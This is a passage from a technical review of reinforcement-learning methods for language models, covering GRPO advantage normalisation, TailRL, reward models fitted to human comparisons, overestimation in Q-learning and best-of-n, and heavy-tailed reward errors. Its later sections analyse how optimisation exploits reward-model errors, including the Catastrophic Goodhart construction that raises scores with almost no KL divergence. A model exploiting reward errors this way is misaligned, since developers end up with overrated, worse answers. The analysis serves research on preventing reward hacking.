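A median barely moves when one score is far too high. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) therefore subtracts the group's median score instead of its mean, then divides by the median distance from that median. This is meant to stop one unusual score from turning another answer's advantage from positive to negative, which happens most in small groups. When a small model learned from two answers per question, the method raised its accuracy on school maths problems from 78.9% to 83.5%. With four answers, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 84.0%, and with eight there was almost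 no gain.

A median alone cannot solve the problem of a huge score. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that subtracting a robust centre and dividing by a common scale always leaves one of two faults. If the scale ignores the outlier, the outlier's advantage grows without limit. If the scale is large enough to contain the outlier, the differences between the other answers vanish. They therefore also shrink each answer's distance $u$ from the centre to

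$$\chi(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}},$$

which leaves small distances almost unchanged and never exceeds $\kappa$.

The table applies each approach to the eight scores. The last three rows simplify both published methods by using the plain median, 0.55, as the centre. The last row also uses $\kappa = 1$.

| Method | Wrong score of 10 | Answer scoring 0.8 | Gap between 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
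| GRPO | 2.64 | −0.28 | 0.19 |
| Subtract the mean, no division | 8.31 | −0.89 | 0.60 |
| Median centre, divide by the median distance | 47.25 | +1.25 | 3.00 |
| Median centre, divide by the root-mean-square distance | 2.82 | +0.07 | 0.18 |
| Median centre, shrunken distances | 2.50 | +0.61 | 1.44 |

Shrinking the distances lets the model keep learning from the ordinary answers. But the wrongly scored answer still gets the largest advantage, so training makes it more likely. The formula would also shrink a deserved score of 10.

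Li, Tian and colleagues tested the effect of an extreme score on 5,000 saved groups of 16 answers by moving one score in each group by 16 times the standard deviation of all the scores. With GRPO's formula, 3.6% of the contrast between the other answers remained, compared with 3.5% with a robust centre alone and 52% with shrunken distances.

The benefit was smaller in actual training, which may contain few errors as large as those in the stress test. The full method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks by 3.97 percentage points when a reward model scored the answers. Robust reward handling alone added only 1 point. The full method also changes how training treats shifts in the probabilities of individual words, and that change alone added 2.2 points.

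### A single success on a hard problem

An automatic checker that only marks answers right or wrong cannot give an unusually large reward, but a correct answer can still be an outlier if it is rare. When one of 16 answers is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong answer −0.26. When eight of the 16 are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of only 1. Pu, Li and colleagues warn in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) that one lucky attempt can therefore dominate a group's update. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that such an update is noisy because there are no other successes to average out the accidental features of the correct answer.

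The group as a whole doesn't push unusually hard, however. Bay and Yearick show that with $k$ correct answers out of $G$, the update is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-),$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average directions that would make the correct and the wrong answers more likely. The fraction is 0.24 for one success in 16 and 0.5 for an even split. The lone success dominates because it supplies the whole of $\bar{s}_+$.

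A single correct answer can dominate its group's update without biasing the average update. Suppose the model solves a problem 5% of the time and gives 16 answers per group. In 44% of groups every answer is wrong and nothing changes, and in 37% exactly one is right. If training subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, the average update over all groups is the true policy gradient times 15/16. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for that factor.

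The lone success even gets slightly too little credit. Its advantage before division is 0.9375, but it would be 0.95 if it were calculated from the true success rate. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that the advantage of correct answers to hard problems is underestimated on average in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. This is consistent with the unbiased average, which also includes the groups where every answer fails.

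GRPO can also give large advantages to lucky guesses. If a model guesses 16 times on a four-option question, about four guesses are right, and GRPO gives each correct one an advantage of 1.73. About 5% of the time only one guess is right, and its advantage is 3.87. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) replaced these with a constant advantage for correct answers and adjusted the advantages of wrong answers to balance it. A small model's average score on four maths benchmarks with few possible answers rose from 38.5% to 43.1%. On four benchmarks with open answers, where guessing rarely works, the average hardly changed.

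Pu and colleagues recommend larger groups instead. If each answer has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers rises from 34% with eight answers to 81% with 32. A larger group also tends to contain more right answers, which makes it easier for training to separate what they have in common from what was accidental.

### When dividing makes a jackpot count too little

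Dividing rewards by their standard deviation changes the goal of training. With right-or-wrong scores and large groups of sampled answers, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time gets about 2.3 times as much weight as one it solves half the time. Within each problem, training still favours right answers over wrong ones.

With more than two possible scores, dividing by the standard deviation can favour the option with the lower average reward. Suppose a model chooses between a sure 18 points and a 10% chance of 270, so the gamble is better by 9 points on average. In a group of eight answers, four take the gamble and four take the sure payment. About 66% of such groups contain no win, and each gamble then gets an advantage of −1, for a total of −4. Another 29% contain exactly one win, but that win also inflates the standard deviation, so the four gambles' advantages add up to only +1.15.

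The gambles' advantages total −2.2 on average over all possible outcomes, and training moves the model towards the worse option. The same happens if only one of the eight answers takes the gamble, or if seven do. Without the division, the average total is +18 points and training moves the model towards the better option. Training also moves it towards the better option with the division if the group has 64 answers, half of them gambles.

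GRPO can overreact to a single large score and still underweight a rare large reward over many groups. People who rely on a few memories when choosing make an error similar to the second, because in both cases most small samples leave out the rare reward.

### Training for the best of many attempts

Some developers want a model to produce an occasional excellent answer, because they will generate many answers and keep the best. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, train for this directly with a method they call TailRL. For scores between 0 and 1, they take the chance $p_\theta(\tau)$ that an answer scores above a threshold $\tau$, and maximise the average logarithm of that chance over all thresholds:

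$$J = \int_0^1 \log p_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Ordinary training maximises the average score, which is the same integral without the logarithm. The logarithm gives each threshold a weight of $1/p_\theta(\tau)$, so a score the model reaches 1% of the time gets 100 times the weight of one it always reaches. The gradient of $J$ also equals the sum, over every $k$, of the gradient for the best of $k$ attempts weighted by $1/k$, so developers don't have to choose a number of attempts in advance.

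In practice, TailRL works from a finite group of answers and, at each score threshold, splits one unit of credit equally among the answers that exceed it. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. All four share the credit up to 0.2, three share it from there to 0.5, and the best answer gets all the credit above that. Their weights are 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.65, so the best answer counts 13 times as much as the worst, although its score is five times as high. Training then subtracts the average weight from each.

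The method can lower average performance. In the earlier choice between a safe action worth ½ and a risky one worth 1 with probability ¼, a policy that maximises $J$ takes the risky action two-thirds of the time. Its average score on a single attempt is ⅓, compared with ½ for always taking the safe action. Its best score averages 0.53 over two attempts and 0.92 over ten, while the safe policy stays at ½.

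An earlier method by Walder and Karkhanis trains for the best of a fixed number of attempts. With eight attempts, a reward threshold that the model passes 1% of the time gets a weight of about 7.5, but one that it passes 90% of the time gets almost none, so the model has little incentive to improve its ordinary answers further. TailRL gives the second threshold a weight of 1.1.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues compared TailRL with GRPO and with RLOO, which is similar to GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In text mazes, they started from models that found a shortest path as rarely as once in 10,000 attempts. TailRL learned from these rare successes, while the other two did not improve reliably. When the starting model succeeded about 1% of the time, the three methods performed much more similarly.

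Models trained with TailRL or RLOO to click on the right part of a screen were about equally accurate on a single attempt. But the larger TailRL model needed four attempts to match the success rate that RLOO reached with 1,024, and the smaller one needed eight.

The methods differed most clearly when a model had to make computer programs run faster. An incorrect rewrite scored 0 and a correct one scored its speedup, so copying the program unchanged scored about 1. Before training, only 2.1% of the rewrites were both correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the programs. The model trained with TailRL produced more incorrect programs, but its average score during training reached 2.92. On test programs, its best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, while the other two methods achieved no speedup.

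Favouring the tail also gave the higher average reward here. GRPO and RLOO, which aim to maximise that average, instead converged on a small, dependable reward. Dividing by the standard deviation can't fully explain this failure, because RLOO doesn't do it. Once a model almost always copies, it hardly ever produces a faster program to learn from.

The best result is the right goal when someone can generate many attempts, reliably identify the best one and discard the failures without much harm or expense. Making a program faster meets these conditions, because developers can test each version for errors and time the ones that work to find the fastest. The best result is the wrong goal for a chatbot that gives a patient a single medical answer, because the patient gets that answer even if it is the model's worst.

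Reliable scoring matters even more with TailRL than in ordinary training, because TailRL gives an overrated answer the same weight as an excellent one with the same score. When the scores in the group with the mistaken 10 are rescaled to fit between 0 and 1, the wrong score is 12.5 times as high as the best genuine one, but TailRL gives it 51 times the weight before subtracting the average.

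## Reward models trained on human comparisons

When a task has no automatic checker, training scores often come from a reward model. Developers fit this model to comparisons in which people pick the better of two examples of behaviour. The standard fitting method assumes that people judge each example by its total reward. If they judge by the highest reward instead, the model can learn to overestimate that reward.

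### From comparisons to scores

A typical judge watches two short clips, for instance of a simulated robot trying to walk. The reward model gives each step of each clip a score, and the scores in a clip add up to its total. If clips A and B have totals $R_A$ and $R_B$, the model predicts that the judge will prefer A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. If two options have equal totals, each has a 50% probability of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises an option's probability to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) reports that most research in this field still assumes that judges choose by total reward.

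A judge who adds up the rewards on the two ten-step paths gets 20 for the steady path and 16 for the peak path. With this four-point lead, the formula gives a probability of about 98% that the judge chooses the steady path.

### If the judge follows the peak

Now suppose the judge goes by the largest reward and prefers the peak path. The reward model has to give that path the higher total. If other comparisons have already fixed the steady reward at 2, the final reward at 6 and an empty step at 0, the model can only change its score for the 10. Calling that score $p$,

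$$p + 6 > 10 \times 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > 14.$$

How far $p$ rises above 14 depends on how consistently the judge picks the peak path. It reaches 16.2 if the judge picks that path 90% of the time, and 18.6 if the judge picks it 99% of the time. If the judge never picks the steady path, every increase in $p$ improves the fit, so $p$ keeps rising until training ends or a penalty on large scores stops it.

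The inflated score then causes mistakes elsewhere. Suppose a program can collect either six rewards of 2 or one reward of 10 followed by five steps with no reward. The six small rewards total 12, but the model scores the single reward above 14. A program that follows the model's scores takes the 10 and earns two points less than it could have.

A judge who cares only about the largest reward would approve of that choice. But the model's scores don't fully match this judge's preferences either, because the model adds peaks together. Suppose one path has two rewards of 10 and eight steps with no reward, and another has one reward of 10 and nine of 1.5. The judge would rate them equally, since both have a peak of 10. The model scores the first path higher, although its rewards total 20 and the second path's total 23.5.

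A sum can match such a judge over many comparisons only if its scores are extreme. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and an empty step scores 0, one 2 has to outweigh ten 1s, one 3 has to outweigh ten 2s, and so on. A 10 therefore has to count more than a billion times as much as a 1.

A reward model can also fit the judge's preference without inflating the peak. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons determine how clips rank but not a unique reward for each step. The table shows four sets of scores that make the two ten-step paths equal. Any further change in the same direction makes the model score the peak path above the other.

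| What the model changes | Score for the 10 | Score for a 2 | Score for an empty step | Six 2s | One 10 and five empty steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (true values) | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Only the 10 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Only the 2 | 10 | 1.6 | 0 | 9.6 | 10 |
| Only the empty steps | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 12 | 12.5 |
| Everything, as little as possible | 10.02 | 1.76 | 0.19 | 10.55 | 10.99 |

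The last row has the smallest sum of squared changes, and it barely changes the 10. The steady reward occurs ten times and the peak only once, so lowering each 2 slightly has far more effect than an equal change to the 10. A strongly inflated peak therefore requires other comparisons that determine the ordinary rewards. All four sets of scores still get the later choice wrong.

### Judging where a clip leads

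There is good evidence that people don't simply add up the rewards in a clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, taught people a game in which a van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a dollar or two. The grid also had coins to pick up and roadblocks to avoid. The participants played the game and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 judgements from 50 people.

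They compared two accounts of these judgements. One is the usual sum, which they call the partial return because a clip may show only part of a task. The other is regret, the amount a clip gives up compared with playing perfectly. If every move has a predictable result,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\,\sum_t r_t + V^*(\text{end})\right],$$

where $V^*$ is the most that a perfect player could still earn from a given position. Suppose every move costs 1 and a van makes two moves. Its partial return is −2 whether it drives towards the destination or away from it. Its regret is 0 if it drives straight there and 4 if it drives away, because it has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back.

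Regret fitted the judgements better than partial return. The average loss, which is lower for better predictions, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers the judges actually gave. Both models leave much of what people chose unexplained.

When trained on about 90 judgements or fewer, reward models based on regret also led to nearly perfect play more often than those based on the sum. With about 180 or more, both always led to nearly perfect play.

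These results are evidence against the idea that people judge clips by total reward, but they are not evidence that people prefer peaks. The people in the study seem to have cared where the van ended up, which is sensible because the game continues after the clip. The two ten-step paths start at the same point and nothing follows them, so the steady path has a regret of 0 and the peak path a regret of 4. Someone who judges by regret would therefore choose the steady path as reliably as someone who adds up the rewards.

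The sum causes a different problem when outcomes depend on luck. In the earlier choice between a sure 36 points and a 10% chance of 270, a judge comparing clips of single outcomes prefers a win to the sure payment, and the sure payment to a loss. If the judge is perfectly consistent, these answers fit any score for the win above 36. A model that scores the win at 300 gives the gamble an expected score of 30, which is less than the sure payment, but a model that scores it at 400 gives the gamble 40, which is more. Knox and colleagues use a similar example to prove that perfectly consistent comparisons of totals can fail to identify the best policy. So a reward model could come to favour a long shot even if its judges had no bias towards large rewards, because their comparisons set no upper limit on the score for a win.

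### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) shows that if people judge by regret, a model that assumes they judge by total reward learns an approximation of the optimal advantage instead of the reward. The optimal advantage is how much worse an action is than the best one available, so the best action scores 0 and worse actions score below 0.

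On the ten-step paths, the only decision is which path to take. Turning onto the peak path loses four points, so that step scores −4. Every later step scores 0, including the one with a reward of 10, because there is nothing left to decide. Scores learned from judges of this kind therefore don't show the peak.

Using these scores as rewards does no harm if they are exact, since a program that maximises their sum still plays perfectly. But small errors can cause problems. If the best action in some position scores slightly above 0, a program may be able to go in circles, collecting that score repeatedly. Depending on the errors, it may also learn to avoid finishing a task or to finish it too soon. Knox and colleagues could prevent these problems by shifting the scores so that the best action in each position got exactly 0. In 90 small grid worlds, a program that maximised the shifted scores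 behaved just like one that always picked the highest-scoring action.

Chatbot developers usually treat a whole answer as a single step, so the sum of rewards has only one term. This largely removes the distinction between partial return and regret, along with the reason to inflate the reward for one part of an answer. If one brilliant paragraph wins readers over, the reward model can learn to score such answers highly without misjudging any other part. The high score is an error if readers would no longer prefer the answer after weighing all of it.

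### Getting judges to follow the formula

Developers could try to get people to follow the formula instead of changing the formula to suit people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested this with versions of the delivery game. Some judges saw each route's partial return or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these measures before they started. Another experiment changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or one about good decision-making.

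| What the judges got | Judges per group | Moved towards the sum | Moved towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure on the screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, judging in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| A reworded question | 9 | Slightly | No clear change |

Showing judges the figure worked, but it requires knowing the true rewards, and a developer who knew those would not need judges. Training judges is more practical, but it was tested only on small groups. When judges applied their training to a new game, those who had learned to calculate regret did no better than untrained ones, possibly because the calculation was tiring. Still, the untrained judges in that experiment followed regret more closely than the trained ones followed the sum.

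Teaching people to compare clips by total reward did not always help. In the original game, reward models fitted to judges who had learned to do this led to worse play than those fitted to untrained judges. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to information that comparing sums leaves out. For example, adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher total. But it changes the reward for a move from -1 to 1, so the van gets the highest total by never reaching its destination.

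None of these experiments tested for a bias towards peaks. If such a bias exists, the results suggest that showing judges a running total, or having them practise keeping one, would reduce it. This fits the earlier finding that people can average a sequence of numbers reasonably well when asked to.

### Learning a weight for each moment

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, changed the formula. One of their reasons was psychological research on how strongly remarkable moments affect people. Their model replaces the plain sum with

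$$R = \sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t,$$

where the weights $w_t$ add up to 1. A neural network works out each weight from the whole clip, so the same event can matter more in one clip than in another. Each reward $\hat r_t$ can also depend on everything that has happened so far, whereas the standard model considers only the current step.

This formula can explain a preference for the peak path without increasing the reward of 10 itself. The steady path scores 2 whatever the weights are. The peak path scores 1.6 with equal weights of 10%, but it wins if the weight on the 10 rises above 14% and the final reward keeps its 10%.

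When Kim and colleagues train a policy, they use the learned rewards and drop the weights. This could remove a judge's bias if the network had learned that bias as part of the weights. But one can't tell from a single choice between the two paths whether the judge overrates the 10 or gives it too much weight. Other clips with the same event might help. Dropping the weights would be a mistake if the judges had good reasons for caring more about certain moments.

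The model did well with real human judgements. The table gives average scores on three groups of simulated robot tasks, where higher is better.

| Source of the rewards | Mazes | Running and hopping | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Model with memory but no weights | 24 | 71 | 69 |
| Preference Transformer | 49 | 84 | 75 |
| True task reward | 59 | 84 | 79 |

Memory alone doesn't explain the large gain in the mazes, but the weights may not explain all of the rest, because the model without weights also used an older type of network. Kim and colleagues also found that the weights picked out critical events in the clips. But an event can be critical because it decides whether the robot succeeds, and a judge who pays attention to it isn't necessarily overrating it.

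Later work has moved away from scoring isolated steps, but it has not focused on peaks in particular. *PrefMoE* (2026) combines several preference models and notes that two clips often differ in a pattern across the whole clip. *PAWS* (2026) learns an advantage function from comparisons and updates the policy on whole segments, which avoids relying on the estimate for any single step. The reason-guided method collects judges' reasons for preferring a clip and trains the model to predict those reasons as well. If judges mentioned a single impressive moment, their reasons could reveal a peak bias that would not be visible from their choices alone.

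Assmus and colleagues do not use a reward model. They assume that judges add up the rewards in a clip, then add a rough guess at how well the same policy would do afterwards. This is easier for judges than estimating regret, which requires some idea of perfect play. Nothing comes after the ten-step paths, so under this assumption judges would also prefer the steady path.

### Whether judges favour peaks

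In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) warned that, because watching a video takes time, judges may give extra weight to its most intense moments and its later parts (the peak-end rule). Hoping to reduce this effect, they showed each pair of videos side by side, on a loop and with no time limit. They did not test whether the effect existed or whether looping helped.

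They also found outliers unrelated to peaks. When they used the Bradley–Terry model to score whole clips, most clips scored close to zero and a few scored thousands of times higher or more. A single mistaken judgement could reorder the whole ranking. The scale may explain part of this spread, because the algorithms they tried normally return the exponential of the score, which turns a lead of 7 into a factor of about 1,100. They switched to a method based on a bell curve, which gave more even scores.

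As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tested directly whether people give the peak extra weight when they compare clips of behaviour or rate conversations. The nearest evidence on conversations is mostly about endings. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), the overall rating depended more on later replies than on earlier ones. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports that a successful suggestion in the last exchange counted for more than earlier successes. But *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) found that early exchanges carried more weight.

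One result suggests a peak effect. *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* (2021) compared several ways of predicting how satisfied people were with a whole conversation. The quality of the single best answer predicted satisfaction most accurately, but it agreed with people's ratings less than 60% of the time. People looking for information may also have good reason to judge a conversation by its best answer, because one correct answer can be all they need.

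Raters' scores may depend on whether they can look back at what they are judging. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) found that the average rating of the individual replies matched outside raters' scores for a conversation reasonably well, but not the participants' scores. The outside raters could reread the conversation, while the participants had to rely on memory. This gives some support to Bewley and Lecue's use of looping videos, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

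Researchers who label emotions largely assume that the peak-end rule holds. *PREFAB* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the rule strongly affects how people label their own feelings afterwards, and uses it to reduce labeling effort by asking for labels mainly around peaks and endings. However, rating one's own feelings is a different task from judging a robot.

In the most recent related experiment, a model inspired by the rule did worse than a simpler alternative. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people who were supervising a robot arm and could stop it at any time. The model inspired by the rule assumed that people's opinion of the robot rose to a peak and then dropped, while the alternative assumed that it fell steadily until they stepped in. The steady-decline model predicted the time left before a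 correction with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for the peak model, and was also better at identifying what the person wanted the robot to do. But the experiment studied when people lose patience and didn't ask them to look back on a finished clip, so it can't show how much a peak would count in that kind of judgment.

The delivery game would be a good place to test this directly. Researchers could show judges two routes with the same start, finish, total and last reward, one with a single large reward in the middle and the other with several medium ones. The routes would also have the same regret, so a judge who follows either account should have no preference. If judges consistently chose the route with the large reward, researchers could raise the medium ones until the judges switched, which would show how many points the large reward was worth to them. Letting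 only half of the judges replay the clips would show whether replaying helps.

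## What optimising against a reward model does with its highest scores

A reward model can overrate some answers even if the people who judged its training examples had no bias towards peaks, and a program that searches for the highest score will tend to find those answers. The error is in the scores, since the program compares them correctly and picks the largest. In the human cases, people misjudge their options because they misremember how often an extreme payoff came up or give it too much weight.

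### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and someone estimates each with an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54, because picking the highest estimate favours upward errors. This average is 0.85 with three options and 2.51 with a hundred. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should therefore expect to be disappointed.

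Disappointment doesn't always mean the choice was wrong. If all the estimates are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the options, the highest one is still the best bet. But it may not be when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose we add an eleventh option that the chooser knows is worth exactly 1. At least one of the ten worthless options will look better 82% of the time, and anyone who trusts the highest estimate will then get 0 instead of 1.

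### How Q-learning inflates its own estimates

Q-learning, the method behind the game-playing program DQN, takes a maximum of this kind at every step. After an action brings a reward $r$ and leads to a new situation $s'$, the program moves its estimate for that action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The second term estimates the value of the best next action, but it tends to be too high because it is the highest of several noisy estimates. The excess feeds into the estimates for earlier steps. In a game that can go on forever, with a discount factor of 0.95, if taking the maximum added $1 of error at every step, the estimates would eventually be $19 too high.

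*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) tested ordinary Q-learning on roulette. The program could walk away with nothing or place any of 170 bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents per dollar on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, it valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different schedule of step sizes reduced this to about $9.60, still far above the true value. A single lucky win can't explain these figures, because all the bets had almost the same inflated value.

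Van Hasselt's remedy keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and uses each new experience to update only one of them, chosen at random. When the program updates A, it picks the action with the highest estimate in A but uses that action's estimate from B. Because B is based on different experiences, it is unlikely to contain the same overestimate that put the action on top in A. In the example with ten worthless options, this brings the average down from 1.54 to 0.

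The correction can also go too far. If two options are worth 0 and 1, and every estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the ordinary maximum averages 1.20 and the double estimate averages 0.76. The double estimate is too low because A's highest estimate is sometimes for the worse option, and B's estimate of that option is unbiased.

The problem can appear without noise from games of chance. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, found that DQN overestimated its values in all 49 Atari games they tested, although the games were deterministic. The errors came from the network's imperfect approximations. The overestimates did no harm in Pong, but in Asterix and Wizard of Wor the scores dropped as the estimates rose sharply.

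Their version, Double DQN, takes its second set of estimates from an older copy of the network. It raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of human performance. But the older copy shares some of the newer one's errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial fix.

### Picking the best of many answers

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes $n$ answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change, so any harm comes from the selection alone.

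Suppose the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One reward model adds an independent error of the same size to every score. Another scores 999 out of 1,000 answers perfectly but gives the remaining one a random bonus of 100 to 1,000 points. The table gives the average quality of the chosen answer.

| Answers to choose from | Moderate errors everywhere | Rare, huge errors |
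|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

If a reward model makes moderate errors, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch still improves quality, even though half of the winning score is error on average. If a second reward model makes rare but huge errors, the winner of a large enough batch is almost always an answer whose score was inflated by one of them, and its quality is only average. The second model would still score higher on a standard accuracy test, because it ranks 99.9% of random pairs correctly and the first ranks only 75% correctly.

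Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe this in a formula. Let $m(u)$ be the average true quality of answers whose score is higher than a share $u$ of all scores. The best of $N$ answers then has an average quality of

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 m(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

As $N$ grows, the weight $N u^{N-1}$ concentrates near $u = 1$. With 64 answers, nearly half of it falls on the top 1% of scores. Only the ranking of the scores matters here, so a wrong score does the same damage whether it leads by one point or by a million. In group-relative training, the size of a wrong score also affects how the other answers count. More answers can reduce quality only if, somewhere in the ranking, higher-scoring answers are worse on average than those ranked below them.

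Gui and colleagues prove that when quality has an upper limit and the errors are unrelated to quality, the effect of optimisation depends on the tail of the error distribution. If the errors follow a bell curve, quality keeps rising towards its limit. If the tail is exponential, quality levels off, and if the tail is heavier than that, quality eventually returns to the average of a random answer.

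Picking the highest-scoring answer can be worse than picking at random if bad answers have the noisiest scores. Suppose half the answers are good, with a true quality of 1 and score errors with a standard deviation of 1, and half are bad, with a true quality of 0 and score errors with a standard deviation of 3. An answer that scores 6 is then about 12,000 times more likely to be bad than good.

Failures of this kind seem to be uncommon in practice. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, answers scoring in the top eighth were worse than average, and all six involved the same programming task. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, correctness was highest when selecting from two answers and 5.9 percentage points lower when selecting from 32. With three others, any selection reduced correctness, and selecting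 from 32 left it 8 to 17 points below that of a random pick.

Limiting the number of answers raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points in the six bad combinations. But checking the highest scores was not clearly better than ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a limit would help. Real reward models may therefore seldom be as misleading as the one with the rare bonuses.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) instead changes the selection rule. It estimates the shape of the scores for each question and selects more cautiously when many answers score near the maximum, which the paper calls a heavy tail. This method did better than fixed rules on tests of maths, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences. But the shape of the scores may not be enough by itself to predict failures. In Gui and colleagues' data, a measure of the spread of the top scores predicted failures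 poorly, although they did not test *Best-of-Tails*.

How good best-of-n looks also depends on how one measures success. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure it by how often an answer wins a comparison instead of by its average quality, so a huge win counts no more than a narrow one. They prove that earlier, more cautious alternatives are suboptimal by this measure. Plain best-of-n can still favour overrated answers, and they propose a variant that provably avoids this.

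### A huge score from a tiny change

Training against a reward model searches for high scores by changing the policy itself. To keep it from straying too far, developers usually subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities $\pi$ have moved from the original ones $\pi_0$:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

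Keeping a policy close to the original is meant to ensure that it only produces answers the reward model can judge. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat each score as true quality plus an error, and prove that this safeguard can fail when the errors have a heavy tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

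1. Pick a very high score $t$. The original policy gives answers that score above $t$ with some tiny probability $q$.
2. Build a new policy that gives those answers with probability $c/t$, where $c$ is the desired rise in the average score. Leave the proportions among all other answers as they were.
3. The average score rises by roughly $c$ or more, because a share $c/t$ of the answers now scores at least $t$.
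4. The divergence is roughly $\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{c/t}{q}$.
5. Let $t$ grow. With a heavy tail, $\ln(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain in score remains.

The table gives the divergence for a gain of about 10 points. The power-law tail, where $q = t^{-3}$, is heavy, and the other two are light.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of answers above it | Power-law tail | Exponential tail | Bell curve |
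|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

When the reward has a heavy tail, the trick requires almost no divergence from the old policy, however large $c$ is. Kwa and colleagues assume that true quality has a light tail, so this small divergence can change its average only slightly.

If the errors have a light tail, any fixed limit on the divergence also limits how far the average score can rise. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises it without bound.

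The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. In the middle row of the power-law column, the original policy gives an answer above the threshold once in a billion attempts, so a program that learns from its own samples would probably never produce one unless learning from milder errors first made such answers more likely. Kwa and colleagues also expect ordinary penalised training to let both the score and the divergence grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They consider failure more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed level.

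Capping the scores would prevent the unlimited gain, but it would be a bad solution for a stock-trading program, where large profits and losses matter. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises turning a very rare answer into an occasional one much more heavily. In the power-law example, the order-2 penalty would be 11.5 at a threshold of 1,000 and 18.4 at a million. The paper proves that this kind of limit keeps scores from growing without bound for a class of tails somewhat lighter than a power law. The result doesn't guarantee better answers, because a bounded score can still be wrong.

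### The tails of real reward models

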